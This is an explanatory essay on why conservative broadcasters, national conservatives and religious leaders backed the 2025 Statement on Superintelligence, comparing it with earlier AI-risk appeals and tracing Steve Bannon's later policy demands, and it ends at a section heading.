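# Conservative, populist and religious support for banning superintelligence in 2025

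## What did the 2025 statement ask for, and who signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence public call to prohibit the development of artificial intelligence that would outperform every human at essentially every mental task. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI since 2014, released it on 22 October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. So did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. The best-known earlier appeals, in 2023, had come mostly from researchers and technology executives. Dastin's Reuters report on the launch, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, described Bannon's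 support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration.

Superintelligence here means AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human. But CBS News noted in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* that some people use "AGI" for what others call superintelligence.

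The populist right is the part of the American right that sets ordinary citizens against elites, including technology companies. Bannon is its best-known voice on AI. The tech right consists of technology investors and executives who are allied with Trump and favour fast, lightly regulated AI development. National conservatism is a movement that puts nation, family and religious tradition ahead of free markets.

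### The text and its two conditions

In a short preamble on the website of its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute grants that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, but notes that many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the worries this raises, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

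The statement itself is 30 words long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and want it kept in place until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

To meet the scientific condition, researchers would have to agree broadly that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, not just that they can build it. The drafters did not say how broad the consensus must be, which disciplines count, or who would declare it reached. In the press release, Bengio set a very high standard, writing that scientists must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or malicious use. The statement sets a lower standard, so someone could sign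 it while thinking Bengio's was unreachable.

The public condition is separate, so the prohibition would stand if most people did not want a design, even if every expert declared it safe. The statement also leaves open how to measure public support, naming no vote, level of support, or country whose public would decide. FLI released an American poll on the same day as the statement, as evidence that the support was missing.

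Both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, and strictly read, the wording does not require anyone to lift it even then. It also does not specify who would impose the prohibition. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, told CBS News that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in, but that is his interpretation and not part of what the other signatories signed.

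FLI's own documents define superintelligence slightly differently. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" cognitive tasks. (FLI issued the release at the launch in October 2025, but the page is now dated 27 March 2026.) A prohibition based on the press release's wording would take effect earlier, because it would cover systems that still trail people at many tasks. The preamble's definition is the one that appears beside the signatures.

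### Whether it is a ban

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the statement but wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said the signatories were only asking for proper safeguards, since the companies building the technology themselves see a substantial risk that it will wipe out humanity.

Russell's allies were less careful with the word "ban." Tegmark said in the press release that experts want to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter for that month was headlined *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind one of the 2023 appeals, called the proposal a moratorium in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, using the other term Russell had ruled out.

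Russell has a point about the scientific condition. Medicines regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and nobody calls this a ban on medicine. But the statement differs from drug regulation in two ways. A drug company may develop its product while it waits for approval, whereas the signatories would prohibit development. The public condition is also unlike a safety rule, because no engineering measure could satisfy it.

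The most substantial criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball mainly objected to the idea of "until proven safe". He could not see how existing research would continue in practice under such a rule, and if he is right, the prohibition might block the work that a scientific consensus would need. He added that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had supposed that the drafters included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Ball also objected that stopping everyone everywhere from building superintelligence would take a global body with enormous power, which he thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan,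 a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the document a "Stop AI" letter.

Defenders answered that people can reasonably make a public demand before working out a policy. The essayist Scott Alexander argued that a shared statement of values lets people see how many others agree, after which they can draw up plans. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners called on governments to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. That seems right, and it leaves the defenders with a principle but no way to put it into practice. Kokotajlo, one of the defenders, conceded this, saying that the statement was common sense but not a detailed policy proposal.

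Mowshowitz, another signatory, offered the narrowest reading. He took the text to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. Someone who thinks the technology is decades away should therefore expect the prohibition to change almost nothing for years, and has little reason to call it an attack on all AI. This is a fair answer to Krishnan, who had said he did not expect even AGI soon. It is much less reassuring to a company that expects superintelligence soon, and according to FLI's press release, leading experts thought it was less than ten years away.

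"Conditional prohibition" is probably the most accurate label. The signatories want development forbidden now, with no end date, and they don't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met. "Ban" is acceptable shorthand as long as the conditions are also stated.

### The two appeals of 2023

FLI had also organised the first of the well-known appeals, the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause was to begin immediately, last at least six months and be verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The letter also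 called for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. It said that such weighty decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders", a line that would have suited a populist speech. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that FLI did not want to halt AI research in general. No major company paused, and Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was then quietly founding his own AI company.

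The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not request a law, a pause or any other specific action. On its *Statement on AI Risk* page, CAIS explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them were concerned. The statement's brevity helped attract signatures from the industry. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

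The 2025 statement is more prescriptive than the extinction statement and less prescriptive than the pause letter, as Mowshowitz observed. It contains a demand, which the extinction statement lacked, but almost none of the pause letter's detail. It goes further than either in duration, because the ban would not expire automatically as the six-month pause would.

### The three lists of names compared

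The table lists well-known signatories of each text by group. "None prominent" means that neither the organisers nor the press singled out anyone from that group. Two of the lists have tens of thousands of names, so a pastor or conservative radio host may still have signed in 2023.

| Group | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
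|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, more than 100 professors of AI | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao |
| Company founders and executives | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Mostaque | Wozniak, Richard Branson, Mostaque |
| Politicians and officials | Andrew Yang | Ted Lieu, Kersti Kaljulaid, Baburam Bhattarai, two British peers | Mary Robinson, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, seven former members of Congress |
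| Conservative media | None prominent | None prominent | Bannon, Beck |
| Clergy and church leaders | None prominent | None prominent | Moore, Kim, Benanti |
| Royals and entertainers | The film-maker Jeff Orlowski | The musician Grimes, the comedian Ramy Youssef | Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Grimes |

The politicians who signed the 2023 extinction statement included a sitting Democratic congressman (Lieu), a former president of Estonia (Kaljulaid) and a former prime minister of Nepal (Bhattarai). Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, also signed it, but as a scholar and not for any church. The 2025 list added former senior national security officials and former members of Congress from both parties. Mullen, a retired admiral, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and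 Rice had been Obama's national security adviser. Several British and European parliamentarians signed the 2025 statement too.

CAIS labels seven of the first ten people on its page as AI scientists and the other three, Altman, Lieu and Bill Gates, as "other notable figures". When Mowshowitz looked at the front page of the 2025 statement, the first ten names were Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and the former congressman Joe Crowley. That makes three scientists, two businessmen, two conservative broadcasters and three people from government. Scientists still came first, but FLI clearly wanted visitors to see Bannon and Beck early. CBS News described their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Because the organisers chose the order, it is evidence of their strategy but reveals little about the make-up of the whole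 list.

The row for executives shrank almost as much as the rows for media and clergy grew. None of the three laboratory heads who signed in May 2023 is among the people FLI named in 2025. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. FLI does count researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

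Part of this difference must come from the texts. A chief executive can easily call reducing extinction risk a priority, but a prohibition would outlaw what several of these companies say they are trying to build. Likewise, a conservative with no interest in a technical letter about GPT-4 might have signed a plain sentence about public consent in 2023 if someone had offered one. The lists therefore show who was willing to sign which text, but they are weaker evidence that anybody changed their mind.

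Some of the 2025 signatories had also signed the earlier texts. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed all three. Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu had already signed the pause letter, and Hinton and Grimes had signed the extinction statement. Tegmark told CBS News that until the 2025 statement the debate had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds". CAIS called the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. CAIS is not a neutral judge, but the names above make its claim hard to dispute.

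### The conservative and religious signatories

Bannon hosts the programme *War Room* and was chief strategist in Trump's White House in 2017. Beck is a talk-radio host and the founder of the conservative media company Blaze Media. Neither immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment on the day of the launch, and FLI's press release names them without quoting them, so on that day they had demonstrably endorsed only the sentence itself.

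Moore, an evangelical minister, was among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The article discloses that its publisher receives money from FLI. In his comment for the press release, Moore called for rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, and described the creation of superintelligent machines as dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The first half of that comment repeats, nearly word for word, an open letter that he and another evangelical leader sent to Trump in May 2025, months before FLI's statement. Perrigo reported on the letter in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

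Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many American denominations and churches. His comment is milder than Moore's. He warned against a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and against machines that people cannot control, which would allow building it under the right rules. The statement accommodates both men because it calls for a prohibition that can later be lifted.

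Benanti is a Franciscan friar whom press reports, including Futurism's *Steves Unite*, identified as the Pope's adviser on AI. His signature was the statement's closest link to the Vatican at its launch, but it did not commit the Pope or the Catholic Church to a prohibition.

Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the US Department of Defense, held a different kind of office from this group but used similar language. He had already signed the extinction statement in 2023. His comment for the 2025 release sounded more like a sermon than like defence policy, calling superintelligence without proper safeguards potentially the "ultimate expression of human hubris".

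### The number of signatures

FLI first invited people to sign the statement and then opened it to the public. The Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* reported more than 700 signatories on the day of the launch, and FLI announced over 15,000 by that evening. The count was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement, and CAIS reported more than 50,000 soon afterwards. FLI's newsletter for the month gave "almost 65,000" in its text and "over 65,000" in its headline.

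FLI has since published two higher totals. An undated counter on the statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's page for the pause letter shows 134,015, in a list of related appeals that also includes one from 24 March 2026. The higher total is therefore probably the latest, and the lower one an earlier count. If so, the total roughly doubled after the first month. Even the lower total is more than double the pause letter's 31,810 signatures.

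The Future of Life Institute says it checks every published name on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the result. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration by them. The institute's checks do not cover party or religion, so the total cannot show how many followers of Bannon, Beck or Moore signed.

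## Why did populist media figures and national conservatives turn against superintelligence?

Bannon was hostile to AI long before he signed the statement in October 2025. He came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of their bodies and minds. His programme *War Room* had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) deals with transhumanism and AI together. According to an ABC News report relayed in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*, Bannon was for years one of the few people on the right who railed against unchecked AI.

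Critics on the right use "transhumanism" loosely to mean Silicon Valley's outlook in general, so their objections to it extend easily to superintelligence. Someone who believes that God or nature set human limits for a reason will object to brain implants and edited embryos, and a machine that surpasses everybody at everything looks like the most extreme case of overstepping those limits. On this view the machine is objectionable even if it is perfectly safe, which is why many conservatives who had never read a paper on AI safety were ready to condemn it.

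Allen is more measured than Bannon. In June 2025 he told Salon that people like Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site InfoWars, took the singularity "entirely too seriously". (The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI starts improving itself and progress runs out of control.) He said ordinary conservatives neither knew nor cared about the technology, while a great many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims fell between these extremes and felt "enormous apprehension". Allen did not think Bannon was being literal when he called the leading AI executives horsemen of the apocalypse. But he thought Bannon meant his description of transhumanism as a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself".

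None of this is a prediction that AI will kill everyone, and the remark about Jones suggests that Allen was wary of the most dramatic forecasts. But in 2025 he interviewed Nate Soares, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

### Bannon's quarrel with Musk

Bannon's fight with the technology billionaires, or "broligarchs", started over immigration. In late 2024 Elon Musk was lobbying Trump to support H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Musk wrote on X that he would "go to war" on the issue. Bannon, who thinks the visas are unfair to American-born workers, called Musk evil.

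Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, interviewed Bannon for NPR three days before Trump's inauguration. Bannon credited Musk for backing Trump's campaign and for the idea of a Department of Government Efficiency to cut federal spending. But he was angry that Musk had promoted a post that insulted American workers, and said there was "a fundamental chasm" between them. He said the "oligarchs" of Silicon Valley did not believe in self-government and wanted "techno-feudalism", a society in which a few owners of technology rule over everybody else. Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview* quoted a *New York Times* interview in which he used the term again and said the technology leaders were trying to "pollute" the movement because they had seen its political power.

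The NPR interview does not mention AI, but by June AI was central to Bannon's case. On *War Room* he agreed with AI developers about how much was at stake, calling AI "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He objected to who was in charge of it. He said the "most irresponsible people" were building it because they wanted eternal life, money and power, and that they did not share the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West". He concluded that it "must be stopped".

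Bannon's feud with Musk probably explains why he talked about AI so much more in 2025, and why he talked about it as a question of power, but it doesn't explain where his view came from. Salon suggested that AI might be just another part of Bannon's power struggle with Musk, whose company SpaceX he had recently urged Trump to nationalise. The timing fits, since the feud came first and the loudest warnings about AI followed within months. But Allen had by then been covering the subject for *War Room* for years, and *Dark Aeon* came out before Musk endorsed Trump.

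The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that much of the industry's alarming talk works as marketing, because discussion of superintelligence helps companies raise money. If he is right, Bannon was repeating the companies' marketing when he used developers' predictions to condemn them. But Acemoglu also said he now thought human-level AI might come sooner than he had once expected, and four months later he signed the same statement as Bannon.

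### Glenn Beck

Beck had been discussing the subject on air since at least 2019. In early 2025, just after Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 3, a guest on The Glenn Beck Program recalled their 2019 conversation. Experts at the time expected AGI in 2035 or 2040, but the guest had predicted it by 2028 at the latest and had since moved the date up to 2026. Beck remembered that they had talked about AGI as a "maybe" and superintelligence as a "maybe some day". Now, he said, "We are at the event horizon", the edge of a black hole, from which nobody can turn back.

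The shortening timetable seems to have made him treat the matter as urgent, and each new model from xAI reinforced that urgency. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, he told his audience, according to The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), "This is the last year that we have before things get really weird." The article appears in the record of a House of Representatives hearing held that month.

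Beck's reasons are more varied than Bannon's. One is fear of tyranny: The Blaze reported that he told an interviewer today's surveillance tools and data harvesting would have been horrendous in Hitler's hands. In the same conversation, he compared superintelligence to a superior "alien life form" that could turn out to be hostile. In another Blaze article, he said AGI could turn people into serfs of the big technology companies, which is close to Bannon's idea of techno-feudalism. He also thinks the builders have a religious motive, saying in remarks that The Blaze published, "They feel like they're making a god."

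When Max Tegmark of FLI presented the October statement on Beck's programme, Beck read it aloud, said he had long admired Tegmark, and then urged his audience to sign. The Blaze quoted him as saying, "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology." Beck's own broadcasts, unlike FLI's launch material, show that he understood the statement and agreed with it.

Beck has also expressed views that are in tension with a prohibition. In a commentary for The Glenn Beck Program, he agreed with Trump that America, not China, should lead on AGI: "If anyone must master AGI, it better be us." But he warned against confusing leadership with "reckless speed". These views don't directly contradict the statement, which would prohibit superintelligence but not AGI. However, Beck describes AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, and a country that races to master AGI will find it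 hard to stop there.

By the end of the year Beck was promoting a different remedy. The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), dated 29 December, set out his proposal for a constitutional amendment, the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood", which would permanently deny AI any legal rights. The amendment would settle AI's legal status, but a company could comply with it and still build a superintelligence. Beck may well also want FLI's prohibition on superintelligence, but the amendment was his own idea.

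### The conference of September 2025

National conservatives hold an annual conference, NatCon, where JD Vance made his name before he entered the Senate. The fifth American NatCon took place in Washington in early September 2025, seven weeks before FLI released its statement. About 1,200 people registered, and the speakers included several senior members of the Trump administration. Earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship and monopoly, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). This time many speakers attacked AI itself and the tech right.

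Rachel Bovard, a vice-president of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington training and networking group, called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity straight from the mephitic boardrooms of hell". She defined it as the belief that technology can raise human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities above their present limits. She also jokingly advised any young men of the tech right drawn to "lab grown CRISPR babies" (CRISPR is a gene-editing technique) to "throw away your phones and talk to more girls". Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, called transhumanism incompatible with Americanism.

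Bannon gave the closing remarks. He granted that AI could have tremendous upsides, but said that its downside was "a bottomless pit" that nobody understood. With a jibe about autism, he questioned whether the people in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States, saying that some of them talked about belonging to a network more than to a country. He said that he did not want them making decisions for the American people, and the audience applauded. He also called for a "hard decouple" from China, starting the next morning. Both demands come from the same nationalism, and he was still making them together a year later.

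### Geoffrey Miller's talk

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the conference's fullest case against superintelligence in a talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". Miller is a conservative who worked on neural networks as a graduate student and has followed AI for 35 years. Unlike Bannon and Bovard, he started from the arguments of AI safety researchers and sought to persuade conservatives by appealing to values they already held. He later told fellow advocates that most of them leaned left and were ignoring potential allies in the party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

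Miller began with the risk of extinction. Engineers do not write the rules of a modern AI system line by line, as they do with ordinary software. They train a network on trillions of words, which produces more than a trillion numerical connection strengths that nobody can interpret. He said one person would need about 130,000 years to read them aloud. Because developers do not know how these systems work, they do not know how to make a far more capable one share human interests. Miller cited Bengio and Hinton, and named four company heads who had warned of extinction, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk. He said most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20% or more, and he put it well above 50%. He compared the situation to Russian roulette in which the experts disagree only about whether the revolver holds one bullet or five.

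He had noticed that many people find the extinction argument too speculative to worry about, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if it turned out to be wrong and the industry got its best case. This was clever, because listeners who think the machines will be controllable then have to ask who will control them and for what purpose.

Miller, who teaches, started with schools. So many students already cheat with chatbots that he has gone back to paper tests. The industry proposes to give every child a brilliant personal tutor, and Miller asked whose values the tutor would teach. He expected "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values", which would give the AI companies ideological control over every later generation.

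When he discussed jobs, Miller compared superintelligence to immigration. National conservatives want strong borders against people who compete for jobs and do not share the nation's traditions, and Miller told them that they had left their "digital borders" open. He argued that a few superintelligent systems could copy themselves into billions, faster than any group of immigrants could have children. He said these systems "won't be American in any meaningful sense" and that they would take jobs and never assimilate, marry or worship.

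Economists usually reply that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. Miller answered that a system able to do any human task could also do the new jobs, and would learn them faster than people could retrain. As a remedy, AI executives propose a generous income for all, paid for out of their companies' profits. Miller put the cost at $20 trillion a year, or nearly $60,000 for each American, and doubted that the companies would keep paying it for generations. Even if they did, he argued, husbands would stop being breadwinners, every mother would become a "welfare queen" and every child a ward of the state. Republicans had used such language about poor families for decades, and Miller applied it to the whole population, including his audience.

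Miller also thought that few young people who grew up with witty, tireless and attentive AI companions would find a human worth marrying. He disclosed that he advises a matchmaking company that uses AI, but he distinguished its narrow software, which helps people find a spouse, from systems that take the spouse's place.

Miller's final argument was about idolatry. He said most American AI developers are liberal atheists who have replaced religion with faith in a coming machine. They joke about summoning a "sand-god", so called because silicon comes from sand. Miller took the joke seriously and cited the First Commandment in response.

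Miller concluded that governments should immediately shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide through regulation and treaties. He also wanted a campaign of stigma that treated developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He answered the objection about China by saying that the two countries were racing towards the same cliff. Unlike the October statement, his proposal had no conditions for lifting the prohibition. A few hours after Miller's talk, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, compared technology founders with the Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

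### Weak links in the talk

Miller's weakest claim is that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. A friendly sceptic who read the published text asked for evidence, and pointed out that thousands of well-informed people work at AI companies and evidently do not expect to cause a catastrophe. Miller conceded that he should have written "the more you know about AI risks and AI safety". He defended this version by saying that most people in the world know nothing about the risks and so put the chance at zero.

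The amended claim is much weaker. Anyone who starts at zero can only go up, so it doesn't show what happens when a person who already knows the field learns more. The sceptic also pointed out that people who are already worried are more likely to study AI risk, which would produce the same pattern even if studying it changed nobody's mind. Miller fairly replied that the companies' staff have salaries and shares that give them good reason not to look too closely. That is a reason to discount their optimism, but it isn't evidence that knowledge produces pessimism, and Miller offered no survey that could provide such evidence.

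He also overstated the agreement among company heads. He said "every single CEO" of a major AI company had warned of serious extinction risks, but his list omitted Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Another difficulty is that much of his evidence concerns AI that already exists. Students cheat with today's chatbots, and lonely people have AI companions. These problems are reasons for rules on schools and companion apps, but a ban on superintelligence would not address them. Only the argument about work depends on superintelligence, because it requires machines that can do every old job and every new one.

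The comparison with immigration can also backfire, because a nationalist who wants fewer foreign workers might welcome machines that do those workers' jobs. A conservative writer made this argument within weeks.

### Five arguments, and who makes them

These speakers often combine several objections in one sentence, as Bannon did in June 2025. The table lists the main objections separately because they call for different remedies. It also shows whether each would still stand if scientists proved that a superintelligence was safe and controllable, as the first condition of the October statement requires.

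| Argument | Who makes it | Would proof of safety answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: people build a machine they cannot stop | Miller in detail, Beck in brief, Bannon in general terms | Yes |
| Job loss: machines leave people without work or an income of their own | Miller and Bannon | No, a reliable machine would replace workers faster |
| Elite power: a few companies end up ruling everyone else | Bannon above all, also Beck and Miller | No, an obedient machine would make its owners stronger |
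| Contempt for human limits: the builders want to improve on humanity or make a god | Bovard, Bannon, Beck and Miller; the subject of Allen's book | No |
| Threat to the nation: AI and its makers have no loyalty to America | Bannon and Miller | Only if the right country controlled it |

Only the argument about loss of control would no longer apply. A conservative who holds the other four arguments has much more reason to care about the statement's second condition, strong public support, than about scientific consensus. This probably explains how Bannon and Hinton could sign the same 30 words. It also suggests that they might disagree if researchers announced that they had solved the problem of control. Many of the scientists could then drop their opposition, but Bannon would object as strongly as ever to the people who own the machines.

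The argument about the nation is the least stable of the five, because loyalty to the country can also be a reason to build AGI. Bannon uses the argument against Silicon Valley, but Beck has remarked that America had better be the one to master AGI.

### Is transhumanism the wrong enemy?

Some conservatives thought the conference had chosen a foolish target. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, published later that month, called transhumanism "a fringe notion" that matters less than conservatives think. The article argued that the right had lacked a unifying enemy since the end of communism, and that Hawley and his allies had exaggerated the threat of transhumanism to promote a populism that favours trade unions and heavy regulation. It said Trump's voters had rallied against open borders, racial preferences and censorship, and that transhumanism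 had not motivated mass migration or the tearing down of statues.

Its economic argument reversed Miller's comparison. The writer argued that automation would reduce immigration, because robots could pick fruit and AI could write the code that H-1B visa holders now write, and that anyone who restrains it therefore helps the businesses that want cheap foreign labour. The writer also complained that the word "transhumanism" covers both technological growth in general and the habits of eccentrics such as Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to avoid ageing, whom most Americans find funny and harmless.

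The complaint about the word is justified. Bovard's definition of transhumanism might cover a lot of ordinary medicine, and a term that broad doesn't help a legislator decide what to forbid. Few people call themselves transhumanists, and Miller also gave no figures to support his description of AI developers as a godless cult.

But it matters little how many people believe in transhumanism if the largest companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway. The consequences for workers and voters would be the same whether the companies' engineers believe in transcending humanity or simply want to be paid. Of the five arguments in the table, only the one about human limits depends on the term "transhumanism".

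The claim about visas is weaker, because software that can write a visa holder's code can also write an American programmer's. Bannon opposes the visas to protect Americans' jobs, so he would gain nothing if a machine took those jobs instead. *The American Conservative* conceded that robots might replace people, and accepted "some basic regulations" to stop a machine from taking over the world. The two sides are therefore closer on superintelligence than the article's tone suggests, and disagree much more about unions, automation and what Trump's voters care about.

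### How firm was Bannon's demand for a ban?

In the eleven months after Bannon signed the statement, he made a variety of demands. If prohibition had been his main aim, he would probably have kept asking for it when he could choose his own words.

In late 2025 Steve Bannon was mostly fighting the White House over current policy. He called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" while attacking the administration's plan to put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, according to ABC News reporting cited in AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. In December he spoke out against Trump's executive order limiting states' power to regulate AI, according to Raw Story. That month he also warned that fast, lightly regulated expansion was a trap that would unite left and right against the president, according to Axios reporting cited in AlterNet's *Bannon warns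 Trump is walking into trap*. These objections are to speed and deregulation, and someone with no interest in a ban could have made all of them.

He backed a ban again in March 2026, when he supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration, another text from FLI. Intelligibberish's blog post *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that the declaration called for a prohibition on superintelligence and had the support of more than 40 organisations and 90 individuals. The declaration also covered much else, including criminal accountability for AI companies.

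Two months later, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, made a different demand in a letter to the president organised by the conservative group Humans First. Axios' *Scoop* published extracts. The signatories compared advanced AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that the most powerful models could, or soon would, help people design biological weapons, attack critical infrastructure and manipulate financial markets. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before companies deploy them. They also wrote that America should lead the world in AI innovation. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reported that about three dozen church leaders signed and that the group wanted Trump to impose the rule by executive order.

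Licensing is looser than prohibition in some ways and stricter in others. Under the May proposal, a company could train a superintelligence and keep it in-house, because the government would step in only before deployment. The company could then sell the system if officials approved, without scientific consensus or public consent. But the rule would apply immediately to models nearing release, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence forbids something nobody has yet announced. The letter was therefore the more immediate threat to companies in 2026, and it went well beyond what the White House wanted. Axios noted that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval. On 21 May, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a widely expected AI order that people could have taken for government screening of commercial models.

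*War Room* continued to attack the AI industry over copyright theft and the destruction of jobs, in "episode after episode", according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

In September 2026 Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an FLI event in Washington, straight after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon praised his summary of the risks but disagreed with him on nearly everything else. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted first to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chips and no access to American technology, and then to turn to domestic regulation. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that he preferred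 executive action by Trump because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He complained that the companies wanted to "socialize all the risk with the American people" and keep the profits. Neither article reports that he endorsed Sanders's bill, though it would have done roughly what the statement he signed in October 2025 called for.

The request for executive action was strange because a day earlier Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" and ruled out new federal guardrails. Bannon may have thought that Trump could still change his mind, or that Bannon's audience would not forgive him for bypassing Trump and appealing to Congress, which was about to leave for the elections.

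He was consistently hostile to the companies and wanted the government to restrain them, but his support for a ban was less consistent. Both times he endorsed a prohibition, FLI had written the text. When he spoke for himself, he asked for government approval, executive orders and a break with China, and he does not seem to have pressed for prohibition again after March 2026. He never disowned it either, and a campaigner who wants a ban may reasonably ask for a licensing rule first. His record is consistent with welcoming a prohibition without making it a condition of his support for anything.

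Two weeks after the assembly, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Under this terminology, the statement that Bannon and Beck had signed a year earlier would call for a prohibition on all AI.

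## Why did religious leaders object to superintelligence?

Religious leaders gave four main theological reasons for opposing superintelligence. They argued that God made people in his own image, so no machine should supersede them; that treating a machine as a god is idolatry; that work is part of human dignity; and that people should accept human limits instead of trying to engineer them away. Most of these reasons support caution in building and using AI, but don't support a ban without a further premise. When religious leaders asked for a halt to superintelligence, they relied mostly on the argument, which secular scientists also make, that nobody knows how to control it.

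### The image of God

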